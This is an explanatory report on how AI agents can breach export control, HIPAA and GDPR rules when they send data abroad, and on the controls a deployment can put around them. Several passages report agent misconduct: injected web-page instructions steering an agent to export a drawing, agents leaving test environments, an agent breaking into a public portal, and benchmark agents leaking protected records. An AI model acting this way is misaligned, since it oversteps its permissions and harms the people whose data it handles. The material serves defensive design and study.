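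The buyer who typed the request is a "person" too, and strict liability has no exception for employees. But the buyer had no control over the route, so BIS would have little reason to pursue the buyer instead of the company.

European law usually holds the same party responsible, but on different grounds. The GDPR makes the controller responsible, and Spain's regulator takes the view that an agent's autonomy does not lessen that responsibility. *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* (Hodge, 2026) reports a similar warning from Britain's regulator. If the tool's operator keeps the text to train its own model, European law makes it a controller for that use, with its own duties, but under US export law the operator's purpose does not affect whether the supplier exported the notes.

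The hardest case for the supplier would be a thief hiding instructions in a web page that lead the agent to send the drawing abroad. The supplier could argue that the thief did the exporting, but BIS could reply that the supplier built a system that sends drawings to anyone who can trick it. Just Security's point about tricked models supports BIS.

### Reporting and correcting a breach

Once the supplier learns of the violation, its next decisions count for or against it. BIS treats voluntary disclosure as a mitigating factor, and a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating one. The supplier should notify BIS as soon as possible after discovery and then has 180 days to submit a full account. Its senior management must have authorised the disclosure. The disclosure does not count as mitigating if the government has already learned of the violation from another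 source and begun an inquiry.

BIS has a shorter procedure for minor or technical violations, such as filing errors and lost records, and lets companies report them together once a quarter. A company that isn't sure whether a violation qualifies should use the full procedure. Sending production technology for a military part to a foreign translator doesn't look like a minor or technical violation.

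The ITAR allow less time. The company should notify the State Department immediately and submit the full disclosure within 60 days. The department considers, among other things, why the violation happened and whether it would have granted a licence. Disclosure is normally voluntary, although staying silent counts against the company. It is compulsory if the data went to a country on the list of proscribed countries, such as China, or to a citizen of one.

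A full account has to identify what left, when, and who received it. For an agent, most of this should be in the logs, if logging was on. The logs also contain the controlled text, so an investigator who asks an AI service to summarise them could repeat the export. The EAR's ban on acting with knowledge of a violation extends to storing, forwarding and disposing of the item, so the supplier should cut off access to the copy in Frankfurt and ask BIS for permission before doing anything else with it.

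HIPAA has the clearest incentive for quick correction. HHS may not impose a civil penalty for a violation that did not involve wilful neglect if the organisation corrects it within 30 days. The period starts when the organisation knew of the violation or would have known with reasonable diligence, so a hospital that never checks its agent's logs may let the 30 days pass without knowing a violation occurred.

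Under the GDPR, an unauthorised disclosure can be a personal data breach. The controller must report such a breach to its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. When setting a fine, regulators consider how they learned of the breach and what the company did to limit the harm. A company can't make the transfer lawful afterwards, but it can get the text deleted and stop the agent using the tool.

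### Official action over agents

Regulators have begun to act over what agents do, though the prominent cases are not about transfer rules. In September 2026, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said existing law was enough for now and objected to describing agents as if they were people. He views an agent as a tool and considers the company that instructs it responsible for the result. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The investigation reportedly covers controls on agents, the handling of consumer data and incidents in which agents left their test environments.

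The FTC enforces consumer protection law, not export control or the GDPR, and no agent chose the destinations in the TikTok and DeepSeek cases. So a company trying to predict how BIS or a European regulator would treat a model's choice of destination has to work from the general rules on fault and responsibility.

Published penalties are also a poor measure of how often agents cause illegal exports. BIS closes many voluntary disclosures with a warning letter or no action, and doesn't normally publish those cases. If a company found that its agent had sent a drawing to Frankfurt, reported it and fixed the settings, there might be no public record.

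## Controls that a deployment can put around the agent

The Ohio supplier would rather stop its agent from sending the bracket drawing to Frankfurt than explain the export to BIS afterwards. It can put controls at several points on the data's route, from the file server to the logs. Nearly all of them work only if someone at the company already knows certain facts, such as which files export law covers or where a server runs.

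### Labels and permissions on files

A classification label on a file or folder records which rules restrict it. When an agent requests a file, the file server can compare the label with the agent's permissions and refuse the request if they don't allow access. This is the easiest place to stop a leak, because a file that the agent never opens can't reach an endpoint, a translator or a log.

A file's label has to name the rule that restricts it, as in "EAR, military aircraft part, no licence for France". Software can use that label to determine whether a colleague in Toulouse may read the file, which it couldn't do if the label were only "confidential".

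Labels miss files that nobody classified, which may be most of the files in an old engineering company. They also don't carry over when an employee pastes a paragraph from a labelled drawing into an email. The supplier could treat every unlabelled engineering file as controlled until someone checks it, but that would block a lot of harmless work, and staff who find the agent useless may start pasting text into their own chatbots.

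Permissions matter as much as labels. Guda and colleagues first gave their credit-checking agents far more access than any single case required, because the company's access system was designed for human employees with job descriptions. Access reviews flagged the excess even though no agent had misused it. The supplier's purchasing agent needs access to the folder for one bracket, not the whole file server. If it is also limited to the permissions of whoever is asking, the Indian engineer can't use it to read drawings that the IT department has closed to her, as long as the same limits apply to the agent's memory.

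### Redaction before the model

Guda and colleagues never sent applicants' documents to the model. Their software extracted only the fields that a check required, deleted any free text, and replaced names and other identifying details with arbitrary codes. The table linking codes to people stayed inside the company's systems. If the software couldn't clear the result for the endpoint, it stopped and passed the case to a person.

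The agents could then use only what the extraction form had a field for, and unusual cases went to human reviewers.

Guda and colleagues argue that the text reaching the endpoint is no longer personal data, but this is true only if the model's provider can't reasonably identify the people in it. The EU's Court of Justice took this approach in September 2025, in a dispute over coded comments that an EU agency had passed to a consultancy. An applicant with a rare job in a small town, for example, may be recognisable without a name.

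Redaction works well for personal data because a model rarely needs a name to do its work. It works poorly for the bracket drawing because a forging shop can't quote without the tolerances and heat treatment, which are the details the law controls. But the supplier may not need to show the model the drawing. The model can write the covering letter from the part number and quantity, and the host can attach the file afterwards. This works for a simple request, but not if the shops need the German notes translated into English.

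### Choosing the endpoint by sensitivity

Some systems choose the endpoint according to what the text contains, without changing the text. *ComplianceGate* (Dey, 2026) puts a small classifier in front of the large models. The classifier sorts queries into six groups, based on three levels of difficulty and whether the query contains personal information. Queries with personal information go to a local endpoint, and the rest can go to cheaper models elsewhere. If the classifier's confidence is below 80%, the system treats the query as difficult and containing personal information, so it goes to the local endpoint.

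Dey reports 99.2% accuracy and near-perfect detection of personal information, with 7 milliseconds added per query, but doesn't describe the test set behind those figures. The paper does describe a benchmark of speed and cost, in which Dey ran 600 queries, 200 at each level of difficulty, once through a single very large model and once through models matched to the difficulty. Simple queries typically took 490 to 840 milliseconds with matched models, down from about 1,850, and cost fell by a third on an even mix of queries. Every query ran in one Amazon region in the United States, so the benchmark didn't test routing between countries.

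The classifier is also a poor fit for agents. It reads only the first 128 tokens of a text (a token is a word or part of a word), and the benchmark queries averaged 33 tokens or fewer. An agent's working text opens with standing instructions, which would fill those 128 tokens before the drawing began. Dey trained the classifier on English and lists multi-language detection as future work. It also looks for personal information, which a heat-treatment schedule doesn't contain. A classifier for export-controlled text would be harder to build, because public textbooks use much the same words.

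### How small misses add up

Suppose the supplier has a much better filter, one that catches 99% of controlled passages, and that each of the 20 calls in a task carries such a passage. If the misses are independent, at least one passage gets out in about 18% of tasks (1 − 0.99^20). A buyer who runs 50 such tasks a week would cause a leak in about nine of them. With a 99.9% filter, leaks would occur in about 2% of tasks, or one a week.

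The assumption that misses are independent is questionable. A filter that can't read German will always miss the German notes and always catch the English drawing. If a 99% filter misses either every call in a task or none, only 1% of tasks leak, but every call in those tasks does. The true share of tasks that leak is somewhere between 1% and 20%, since 20 calls with a 1% chance each can't add up to more than 20%.

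Every case averages one leaked call per five tasks, and BIS can in theory count each one as a separate violation.

A second content filter helps only by catching passages that the first one misses, and two classifiers trained on similar text will tend to miss the same ones. A content filter and a limit on where the agent can send data fail for unrelated reasons, so the supplier gains more from combining them than from buying another filter.

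### What residency settings cover

If every passage goes to a permitted endpoint, nobody has to recognise which ones are controlled. Residency settings partly provide this routing. The main providers' documentation described these settings as follows in the second half of 2026.

| Service | What the setting fixes | What can still go elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Storage in one of ten regions, and inference too in the US, Europe and the United Arab Emirates | Inference for the other seven regions; outside MCP servers; account, usage and support data |
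| ChatGPT for enterprises | Storage in the same ten regions, and the model's own computation in the same three | Text extraction from uploaded files, request routing, web search and connected apps |
| Claude API | Inference in the US if the customer asks for it; storage in the US | All inference under the default, "global" |
| Claude Enterprise | Inference in the US for all the Claude apps | Connected services and stored data |
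| Claude on Amazon Bedrock, geographic routing | Processing within the chosen geography | For the newest models, review copies stay in whichever region ran the request |
| Claude on Microsoft Foundry, hosted by Azure | Inference in the US, if the customer picks that type of deployment | Usage metadata, and content that Anthropic's safety systems flag |

OpenAI stores a Toronto customer's content in Canada but may process it for inference, and hold it temporarily, somewhere else, which the customer may not expect. The same applies to British and Australian customers.

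None of these commitments covers outside tools. OpenAI lists its remote MCP server tool as "Supported" in its table of features eligible for residency, but notes beside the entry that data sent to such a server follows the server's own policies. The label alone would mislead an administrator. OpenAI also excludes "system data", which includes the schema for structured outputs, the form a developer gives the model to fill in. If the supplier names a field in that schema after its annealing step, OpenAI does not guarantee the location of that name.

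Inference residency may not keep uploaded files in the chosen region. According to OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, the guarantee covers the work graphics processors do to run the model, but ordinary processors may extract the text from a PDF or Word file in another region. If the bracket drawing is a PDF, its tolerances could leave the country as plain text before the model reads them, and the supplier would have exported them even though its inference setting worked correctly.

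OpenAI's agreement with health care customers doesn't cover web search with live internet access. For customers approved to have no data retained, it can cover a mode that searches only stored pages, but the preview version of the search tool ignores that setting and searches the live web anyway. If the hospital in Tampa turned on the permitted mode but a developer still used the preview tool, every search containing a patient's details could breach HIPAA.

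Setting a default region does not by itself restrict where requests go. Anthropic's *Data residency* describes two administrator settings, a default region and a list of allowed regions. An individual request can override the default, but the service returns an error if the request names a region that isn't on the list. An administrator who sets the default to "us" but ignores the list therefore lets every developer send requests to any region. AWS has a comparable safeguard. If a company's account policy restricts regions, global routing works only after someone adds a specific permission for it, according to AWS, so leaving that permission out blocks it for everyone.

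Somebody will want to revisit the decision to stay in one region, because it costs more. OpenAI charges 10% more for data residency on recent models, Anthropic charges 10% more for US-only inference, and global routing on Bedrock is about 10% cheaper than geographic routing.

A new model can change where data goes even when the settings stay the same. *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (InfoQ, 2026) explains that when Anthropic's Fable 5 arrived on Bedrock in June 2026, customers had to agree to send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. For every earlier model on the service, prompts and outputs had stayed with AWS. A developer could accept the change through the API, and AWS offered no settings page where a compliance officer might have noticed it.

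AWS has since stopped sharing the text. Under AWS's *Data retention*, customers of Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 must instead let AWS keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, and AWS staff may read them. If AWS routed a request to another region, the copy stays there, so the assurance that stored data remains in its original region doesn't hold for these models. If a company sets its retention mode to "none", AWS refuses its requests to these models unless the company has qualified for an exemption.

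None of these settings controls the nationality of the people who can read the text. AWS promises that review happens inside its own boundary, which protects a trade secret from Anthropic but doesn't rule out a deemed export to a reviewer in Virginia who is a foreign national. On Microsoft's service, prompts stay in Azure except for what Anthropic's safety systems flag (Microsoft, 2026). Questions about missile parts probably trigger these systems more often than questions about invoices, so the text that leaves Azure may well be the most sensitive.

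### Government clouds and self-hosted models

A government cloud controls both where systems run and who operates them. Amazon's GovCloud regions are in the United States, and US citizens run them. In May 2026, AWS made AgentCore, its platform for building and running agents, available in the western region (AWS, 2026). That region would suit the supplier's endpoint, but it would not protect data that the agent sends to a translation tool outside it. The supplier also still has to check that each service it uses has the security approval its Pentagon contract requires.

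A company can also run a model itself. OneAdvanced, a British business software company with customers in health care and law, wanted to keep everything in the UK, but its preferred models weren't available there as a managed service. It rented machines in Amazon's London region to run Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, which others can download and run. According to *How OneAdvanced deployed over 50 AI agents on UK-sovereign AWS*, an AWS article written with the company and reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub, OneAdvanced built more than 50 agents in three weeks, hosts its document store in the same region, and has served customers since July 2025.

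According to the article, no user data leaves the UK. But the agents can search the web if an organisation switches that tool on and the user chooses it for a query, and the article doesn't give the search provider's location. The claim is therefore believable for documents and the model, but for searches it depends on what the user's question contains. The machines also belong to Amazon, an American company, so the CLOUD Act can apply to them, though OneAdvanced's design gives Amazon's staff much less reason to touch the data than an ordinary managed service would.

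Keeping a model within a jurisdiction has usually meant using a weaker one, but a company can limit that loss to part of the work. In *From Naïve RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval*, de Costa, Anwar and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built for Ontario Power Generation, an electricity company, to answer questions about its filings to the provincial energy regulator. The system sends images to a less capable model in Canada. Its first version left out charts and figures because no permitted endpoint could read them, so even the weaker model gave it information it had lacked. They consider that model good enough for extracting facts from images, but they do not compare its accuracy with the stronger model's. If it misreads a bar chart, the main model receives the error as plain text and cannot check it against the image.

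AWS recommends a similar division for companies that must keep some data on their own premises. A coordinating program in the cloud decides whether a request needs the local data and, if so, hands the work to a small model running near that data. The small model's answer can still carry regulated information back to the cloud. In the Canadian system, the main endpoint also met the residency rule, so the text could safely return to it. If the main endpoint had been abroad, the description of the picture would have left the country even though the picture itself had not.

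Large organisations may soon have less need to choose between a strong model abroad and a weak one at home. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reported on 3 December that AWS is making Anthropic's and OpenAI's models available inside customers' own data centres. A small parts supplier is unlikely to be among the first buyers.

Software that runs on a company's own machines may still connect to its vendor's servers. When a customer runs the Claude desktop application with a model in its own cloud account, the application still connects to Anthropic for downloads, crash reports and usage analytics. Administrators can turn off most of these connections, including crash reports and analytics, but not the essential downloads. Similarly, a customer of Anthropic's managed agents can run the tools on its own servers, but Anthropic still stores the contents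 of the agent's memory.

### Lists of approved tools

Once the model has read the text, data can next leave through its tool calls. The simplest control is a list of approved tools, as Spain's data protection authority recommends, with the host refusing all others. Each entry needs to list the server's country, its operator, who can read the data, and which contract or approval covers it. Guda and colleagues approved particular functions of a tool for particular tasks, so that an agent allowed to look up a policy can't use the same connection for something else.

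Model gateways, which forward each request to a suitable provider, can also restrict endpoints by region. OpenRouter's *In-Region Routing* warns that a model from an American or European developer may not run in a data centre in that region. OpenRouter's business customers can restrict a team to one region, and the gateway then rejects requests that arrive through another region's address.

To keep the list current, the supplier can contractually require a tool's operator to give notice when it changes its own providers, and can recheck the list every few months. Some changes may still go unnoticed between checks.

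Lists also don't restrict what the agent sends. A freight-quotation service in Rotterdam may be suitable for receiving weights and box sizes, but if it is on the list, the agent can also send it the whole drawing.

### Tracking labels through the working text

Label tracking compares the label on each piece of text with each destination. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning worked out the mathematics in the 1970s for systems that handled information at different levels of sensitivity. Agents complicate this method because a model mixes everything it reads.

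Let P(x) be the set of destinations that may lawfully receive item x, and let W be the agent's working text, made up of items x₁ to xₙ. The host maintains the sets P(x) and never relies on the model to do so.

1. When the host fetches an item, it looks up P(x). If several rules restrict the item, P(x) contains only the destinations that satisfy all of them. A public web page may go anywhere.
2. The working text gets the intersection of its items' sets, P(W) = P(x₁) ∩ P(x₂) ∩ … ∩ P(xₙ), which is the list of destinations that every item allows.
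3. Before adding a new item x, the host checks that P(W) ∩ P(x) includes the inference endpoint and any service that automatically receives a copy, such as the log. If it doesn't, the host keeps the item out.
4. Whatever the model writes gets the set P(W), since any sentence may draw on anything in the text.
5. A tool call to destination d goes through only if d is in P(W).
6. The tool's result gets the intersection of P(W) and any limits of its own, because a translation of the notes is as restricted as the notes. The host then treats it as a new item at step 3.

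Suppose the drawing may go only to an endpoint in Virginia, the supplier's own log and the three American shops. Once the host has added the drawing to the agent's context, the agent can't call the translator in Frankfurt or send the sub-agent a summary. Leaving the export notice out of the summary makes no difference, because the intersection of allowed destinations still applies to the text.

The same rule blocks a harmless search for "average delivery time titanium forgings". As the task goes on, the set of permitted calls can only shrink, and an agent that has read enough documents can't call anything. Security researchers call this label creep. The supplier can reduce the problem by having the agent search first and open the drawing last.

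Two 2025 papers describe ways to keep a file's restrictions from spreading to everything the agent writes. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, by Debenedetti and colleagues, describes a system called CaMeL, in which one model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A separate model, which can't call tools, reads the files and returns values. An interpreter runs the program and attaches to each value a record of where it came from and who may read it. Because the planning model never reads the files, their restrictions don't apply to everything it writes. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, by Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a system that keeps the usual agent loop but lets the host put a tool's result in a variable, which the model can pass on without reading.

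CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks, while enforcing its security guarantees. Without the protection, the figure was 84%. CaMeL also used well over twice as many tokens, which makes each task slower and more expensive. The seven-point loss is modest, but AgentDojo tests defences against attackers, not whether data goes only to permitted countries. The loss would probably be larger at a defence supplier, where almost every task starts from a controlled drawing.

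Label tracking also carries forward any mistake in the original labels, and it can't keep the yearly totals that the American and Chinese volume rules depend on.

### A German patient and an American drawing

Sometimes the intersection is empty. Suppose an American company makes thermal cameras for operating theatres but doesn't have the export licence it needs to send the sensor design to Germany. A camera in a Hamburg hospital gives wrong readings during an operation. To find out why, the company's agent tries to read both the patient's record and the sensor drawing.

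The hospital's contract allows the record to go only to the hospital's own server and to an endpoint in Frankfurt with European staff. The drawing may go only to the company's server in Ohio and to an endpoint in Virginia with no foreign staff. No destination is allowed for both, so no model may read the record and the drawing together.

The host has to notice this at step 3, when the agent asks for the second document. The host sends the whole working text to the model at every step, so if it waits until the next tool call to check, the model call in between would already have exported the drawing or broken the hospital's contract.

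European law alone might not cause this deadlock. While the US adequacy decision stands, a certified American provider can lawfully receive personal data from Europe, and the hospital could approve one. The company could also apply for a licence to use the Frankfurt endpoint for the drawing. Either step would put a destination in both sets but might take weeks.

A quicker way is to divide the task. An agent in Frankfurt reads the record and fills in a short form with the room temperature, the minutes since calibration and the size of the error. An agent in Virginia reads the form beside the drawing. Under step 4 the form inherits the record's restrictions, so somebody at the hospital has to confirm that it reveals nothing about the patient and release it. Security engineers call this release declassification, and the whole method depends on the reviewer's judgement. Dividing the task this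 way works because the form needs no medical details, whereas sending Frankfurt a description of how the sensor fails might well export technology.

A deployment can also send the computation to the data. *Compliance Management for Federated Data Processing* (Kokash, Belloum and Grosso, 2026) describes a prototype built on Brane, a system in which each institution keeps its records and runs approved programs on its own systems. The central coordinator exchanges control messages containing only metadata, and any institution can refuse a transfer. In the paper's example, an analyst who is not allowed to see the data sends a program that runs a statistical test and reads back the result. This approach suits a study of many patients better than a case involving one broken camera. A test program that encodes the sensor's design is also controlled technology, so sending it to Hamburg would be an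 export.

### An egress gateway

The host can enforce these rules only on calls that pass through it. An egress gateway is a machine or program that every outgoing connection must pass through, and it blocks any address that isn't on its list. It also covers connections that bypass the host, such as those made by a software library that reports usage statistics to its maker, or by a script that the agent writes and runs. NVIDIA's *What Is the Best Open-Source Tool for Enforcing Data Residency* (2026), a short page promoting the company's product, describes a typical arrangement, with a model on the operator's hardware, a block on unlisted addresses and a local record of every attempted connection.

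A gateway checks addresses, which give little information about a server's country or operator. If a permitted server forwards the text to Vietnam, the gateway records a permitted connection. The gateway also can't evaluate what an agent does at a permitted address. The Australian statistics portal that OpenAI's agent broke into was a public site with the kind of figures the agent was looking for, so a reasonable list of permitted addresses for that task might have included it.

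The larger gap comes from tools that run on the provider's servers, such as OpenAI's remote MCP tool and web search. When the model uses them, only one encrypted connection passes through the company's gateway. It goes to OpenAI, which is on the allowlist, and the onward connection starts in OpenAI's data centre. To close the gap, the supplier has to switch off the provider's built-in tools and run its own search and MCP connections through the host.

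The gateway is also a good place to keep the running totals that the bulk data rules require, since it sees every task's traffic.

### Staff screening

Screening covers the people who can read the data at rest, in logs or on a screen. The supplier can ask its provider to use only staff who are US persons, and can put the same condition in contracts with its logging company. It can't usefully ask this of every small tool operator, so screening works best when the agent uses only a few tools.

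A company that screens people for access to export-controlled data has to account for both export law and employment law. US export law treats permanent residents and refugees as US persons, and US employment law restricts discrimination by citizenship. A company that requires citizenship for all access may therefore comply with export law but break employment law, unless a contract or another rule requires citizens. In 2023, General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export compliance checks had discriminated against non-citizens.

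Screening also does nothing about a US citizen who opens a log on a laptop in Lisbon.

### Human approval

A person can stop a call that every automatic check has allowed, but only if the host shows the text being sent alongside the rule that covers it and the destination's country and operator.

The number of calls is a worse problem. If the supplier runs 50 tasks a day at 20 calls each, and a careful look takes 15 seconds, someone would spend more than four hours a day approving calls. After the first week, that person will probably approve them without reading. It is better to let fixed rules settle the clear cases and ask a person about the doubtful ones, such as a search query that mentions the part, or a form that a hospital has to release.

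Approval can also change the supplier's legal position, because someone who sees "Frankfurt" on the screen and clicks yes gives the company knowledge it could otherwise have denied having. That is a poor reason to hide the country, since BIS warns exporters against deliberately avoiding information.

### Logs that record each hop's place

Logs let the supplier find a leak in time to meet a 72-hour deadline and show afterwards which calls were lawful, but they don't block any calls. A useful entry gives the time, the destination, its country and operator as the company understood them that day, and the rule or person that allowed the call.

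The Claude API returns a field with each answer showing where inference ran, so the host can easily record it and raise an alarm if the value is anything but "us". The field gives only a country and doesn't show who can open the provider's stored copy.

Guda and colleagues attach the case number to every tool call and write the log entry before the call goes out. Entries are numbered in sequence within each case, so a missing one leaves a gap. The log doesn't store the contents of a call, only a hash, a short code calculated from the text. An investigator who has the drawing can recalculate the hash and confirm that this drawing was sent. The method doesn't help an investigator who doesn't know which document to test, so the supplier should also keep the full text on a server it controls.

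The supplier's logs end at the first outside operator, so they can't show where a vendor's sub-agent sent the brief.

### Back to the titanium bracket

For the request for quotations, the supplier could arrange its controls like this.

| Step | Control | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the drawing | The agent reads only the bracket's folder, with the buyer's permissions | Unlabelled copies in other folders |
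| Running the model | An approved government cloud service, with only US regions allowed | New retention terms when the model changes |
| Translating the German notes | The model does it, and the host no longer offers the Frankfurt tool | Errors in specialist aviation terms |
| Checking delivery times | The host runs the search before the drawing enters the working text | Sensitive words in the buyer's own request |
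| Finding inspection requirements | No vendor sub-agent until the vendor documents every hop | Changes the vendor makes later |
| Logging and memory | Both stay on the supplier's servers, with the drawing's permissions | Notes saved before the company had labels |
| Sending the request | The shops log in and download the drawing from the supplier | What each shop does with its copy |

This deployment gives up the aviation glossary and the sub-agent, and pays about a tenth more for the model. In return, only one outside company receives the drawing before the shops see it, and the supplier can investigate that company properly.

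A list of approved tools that records the country of each tool's servers is most at risk a few months after it is introduced, when an engineer asks for a new tool. If the security team takes three weeks to check the country, and a competitor's engineers get their tools in an afternoon, someone will suggest adding the tool now and filling in the country later.

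## Whether agents should reason about jurisdiction themselves

The controls on the bracket task don't let the model decide where data goes. People decide in advance which folder the agent reads, which region runs the model and which tools the host offers. This works for documents and destinations that people anticipated, but less well for a tool an engineer adds in a hurry, a drawing nobody labelled, or a search query the model words too precisely. In those cases, a fixed rule blocks the call, the data leaves, or the model notices that something may be wrong.

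### Four degrees of jurisdiction modelling

Jurisdiction modelling is an agent's own reasoning about which country's rules apply to a data flow. Agents can do more or less of it. The table shows how four kinds of agent would treat the German notes if the translation tool's description didn't give a location and the notes had no export notice.

| Degree | How the agent behaves | What happens to the German notes |
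|---|---|---|
| None | Picks whichever tool suits the task | The agent sends them |
| Following labels | Obeys restrictions written on files and tools | The agent sends them, because no label forbids it |
| Asking | Also stops when it can't tell where data would go or whether a rule covers it | The agent asks a person before sending anything |
| Legal judgement | Works out which laws apply, decides whether the flow is lawful and acts on the answer | The agent concludes that the notes are probably controlled technology and translates them itself |

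A host that tracks labels blocks a forbidden call whatever the model writes. If the agent has to follow the labels itself, a label such as "no foreign recipients" may appear at the start of a long context, and the model may stop following it by the fiftieth step or treat the case as an exception.

None of the degrees of jurisdiction modelling protects the drawing on its way to the inference endpoint. A model can reason about a document only after the endpoint has received it, so if the endpoint is in Singapore, even a perfect legal analysis would come after the drawing had arrived there. The host can help by showing the model a file's name and label before opening the file. Otherwise, jurisdiction modelling affects only later transfers, such as tool calls, briefs to sub-agents and notes saved to memory.

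### The argument for legal judgement

Some legal scholars want agents to obey the law by design. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) warns that agents able to do expert work on a computer will also be able to break the laws that people break there. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a law-following agent as one that refuses illegal orders and refuses to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. The second part applies to the Ohio task, in which the buyer gives a lawful order and the agent chooses an unlawful way to carry it out.

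Applied to regulated data, the argument runs as follows.

1. Whether a data flow is lawful depends on its content, its purpose, its recipient and the place it goes to.
2. Controls outside the model can check the place, but little of the content or purpose.
3. The agent has the content, the purpose and the destination in front of it.
4. Models can apply the rules to those facts well enough.
5. So agents should judge whether their own data flows are lawful.

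The purpose of a transfer matters mostly in the exceptions to a ban. India's payment rule forbids leaving copies abroad whatever the reason, and a transmission out of the United States is an export whatever the sender intended. But a hospital may send a record to a surgeon who is treating the patient, and the holder of a Type I secrecy order may disclose the invention for business purposes. An agent that understands purpose might therefore help a hospital a lot but would help a payments company little. Knowing where the data is going is not always enough either, because a European company that relies on standard contractual clauses must also assess the destination's law, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls the practitioner's central task.

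The second premise overstates how well outside controls can identify a destination and understates how well they can identify content. An egress gateway has only a network address to go on, which is poor evidence of a server's country. A host that tracks labels has a good deal of information about content, provided somebody labelled the files. The gap is text that has no label or that the model has just composed. Once the drawing is in the working text, letting harmless searches through requires something that reads each query and decides whether it contains technical data.

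The agent does not have to make this judgement itself. A second model could check each outgoing message without the pressure of finishing the task. That weakens the case against outside controls, but the fourth premise matters just as much because a model would still be making the judgement.

### Facts the agent doesn't have

The third premise is right about content and purpose but mostly wrong about the recipient, because the tool's description seldom gives the operator's country and almost never lists the operator's subcontractors or the nationality of its support staff.

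Export rules can depend on the recipient's nationality and location. In an example from Just Security, sending a piece of technology to a Canadian in Canada may need no licence, sending it to a South African in the United States may be a deemed export, and sending it to a Russian in Russia may be forbidden. A model has to rely on what the recipient says about both, and a recipient who wants the technology has a reason to lie.

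The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models showed how hard the question is even for a large company. The order required a licence before Anthropic gave the models to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the company couldn't quickly separate its foreign users from its domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. An agent that has only a name and an email address is in a much worse position to make that distinction.

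An agent might guess a person's nationality from their surname. The guess would sometimes be right, but the supplier would then be treating people differently because of their names. Participants in the law-following AI workshop raised a similar worry, that an agent might learn to use a proxy for a protected characteristic when deciding whom to refuse.

Missing facts are common even in cases written up for a legal test. *ContextLens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had three models go through the GDPR's rules one at a time for each of 628 cases, answering "not sure" wherever the description didn't settle the point. Depending on the model, 98.6% to 100% of cases had at least one "not sure" answer, and the average case had about five to seven.

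A supporter of jurisdiction modelling can reasonably reply that an agent needn't know where a server is if it notices that it doesn't know, which favours asking over legal judgement. But an agent that notices a gap may still respond badly to it. When Li and colleagues combined the models' answers by fixed rules, accuracy on the GDPR cases fell for several models, including from 92% to 83% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one case, which the benchmark labelled as permitted, Microsoft had told its users about a change to its privacy policy. The model's output was that neither consent nor a legal obligation was mentioned and that it was unclear whether a contract justified the processing, and the rules turned that into a violation. An agent built the same way would treat missing information as evidence of a violation.

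### Tests on written cases

Li and colleagues asked models directly whether each case complied with the GDPR, and the models were right 87% to 92% of the time. However, 478 of the 628 cases were violations, so a program that always answered "prohibited" would have scored 76%.

Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Privacy Conductor* on 214 flows of health information taken from HIPAA court cases. The best of seven model configurations agreed with the court-based answer on 87.8% of the flows. But HIPAA prohibited only 20 of the flows, and that configuration permitted 11 of those 20. An agent that misses more than half of the unlawful disclosures isn't a safeguard for a hospital, whatever its overall score. With only 20 prohibited flows in the test, the true rate could be much better or worse.

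Both tests draw on the same public collection, PrivaCI-Bench. The models' training data may include some of the underlying cases, which would inflate their scores. The cases also come with facts that a court or regulator has already gathered. In both respects, the tests are easier than an agent's work.

In their main experiment, Thornton and colleagues separated describing a document from deciding who may have it. They wrote labels for 105 invented clinic documents, and an ordinary program used those labels to decide 2,520 requests. They then had models write the labels instead. The models chose the right sensitivity level for 78% to 86% of documents but matched the full list of permitted roles for 23% to 80%, depending on the model. When the researchers had each configuration label the same documents five times with identical instructions, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 access decisions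 changed from one run to another.

Thornton and colleagues admit that they can't tell a model's mistake from a reasonable disagreement between people, because a single annotator wrote the original labels. The changes between runs don't depend on whether those labels were right, though, and they are the more worrying result for a company that has to explain its decisions to a regulator.

The same split would probably appear with the bracket. A model can tell from the text that the document is a heat-treatment schedule for a forged titanium part. But whether the schedule may go to Toulouse depends on the aircraft, the licences the supplier holds and who will read it there, and the document contains little of this information.

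### Tests of agents at work

Most tests of agents that handle realistic files use contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. As *Capable but Careless* (2026) explains it, people share information in a setting with norms about who may receive it, in what form and for what purpose, and breaking those norms violates privacy. An agent should therefore share what the task needs and nothing else.

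*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents, including some built on recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 936 tasks across email, documents, calendars and other applications. In one task, a recruiter asks for an update on a candidate, and the agent finds a background-check record and sends it to the hiring manager, who doesn't need it. Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code leaked protected information least often, in 32.5% of tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software leaked most often, in 94.4%. All 12 agents completed at least 93% of the tasks, so the leaks didn't come from general incompetence.

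These figures don't measure how often agents leak data in ordinary office work, because Guo and colleagues kept only the tasks on which a trial agent had already leaked and worded the instructions to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing. They also didn't show the agents the privacy rules. The test does show that leak rates differ greatly among strong models and also depend on the software around the model. The same Claude Opus 5 leaked in 43.6% of tasks when it ran in OpenClaw. Running every task five times increased the share of tasks with at least one leak by 4 to 19 percentage points, so a company that repeats the same task every week faces a higher risk than the single-run figures suggest.

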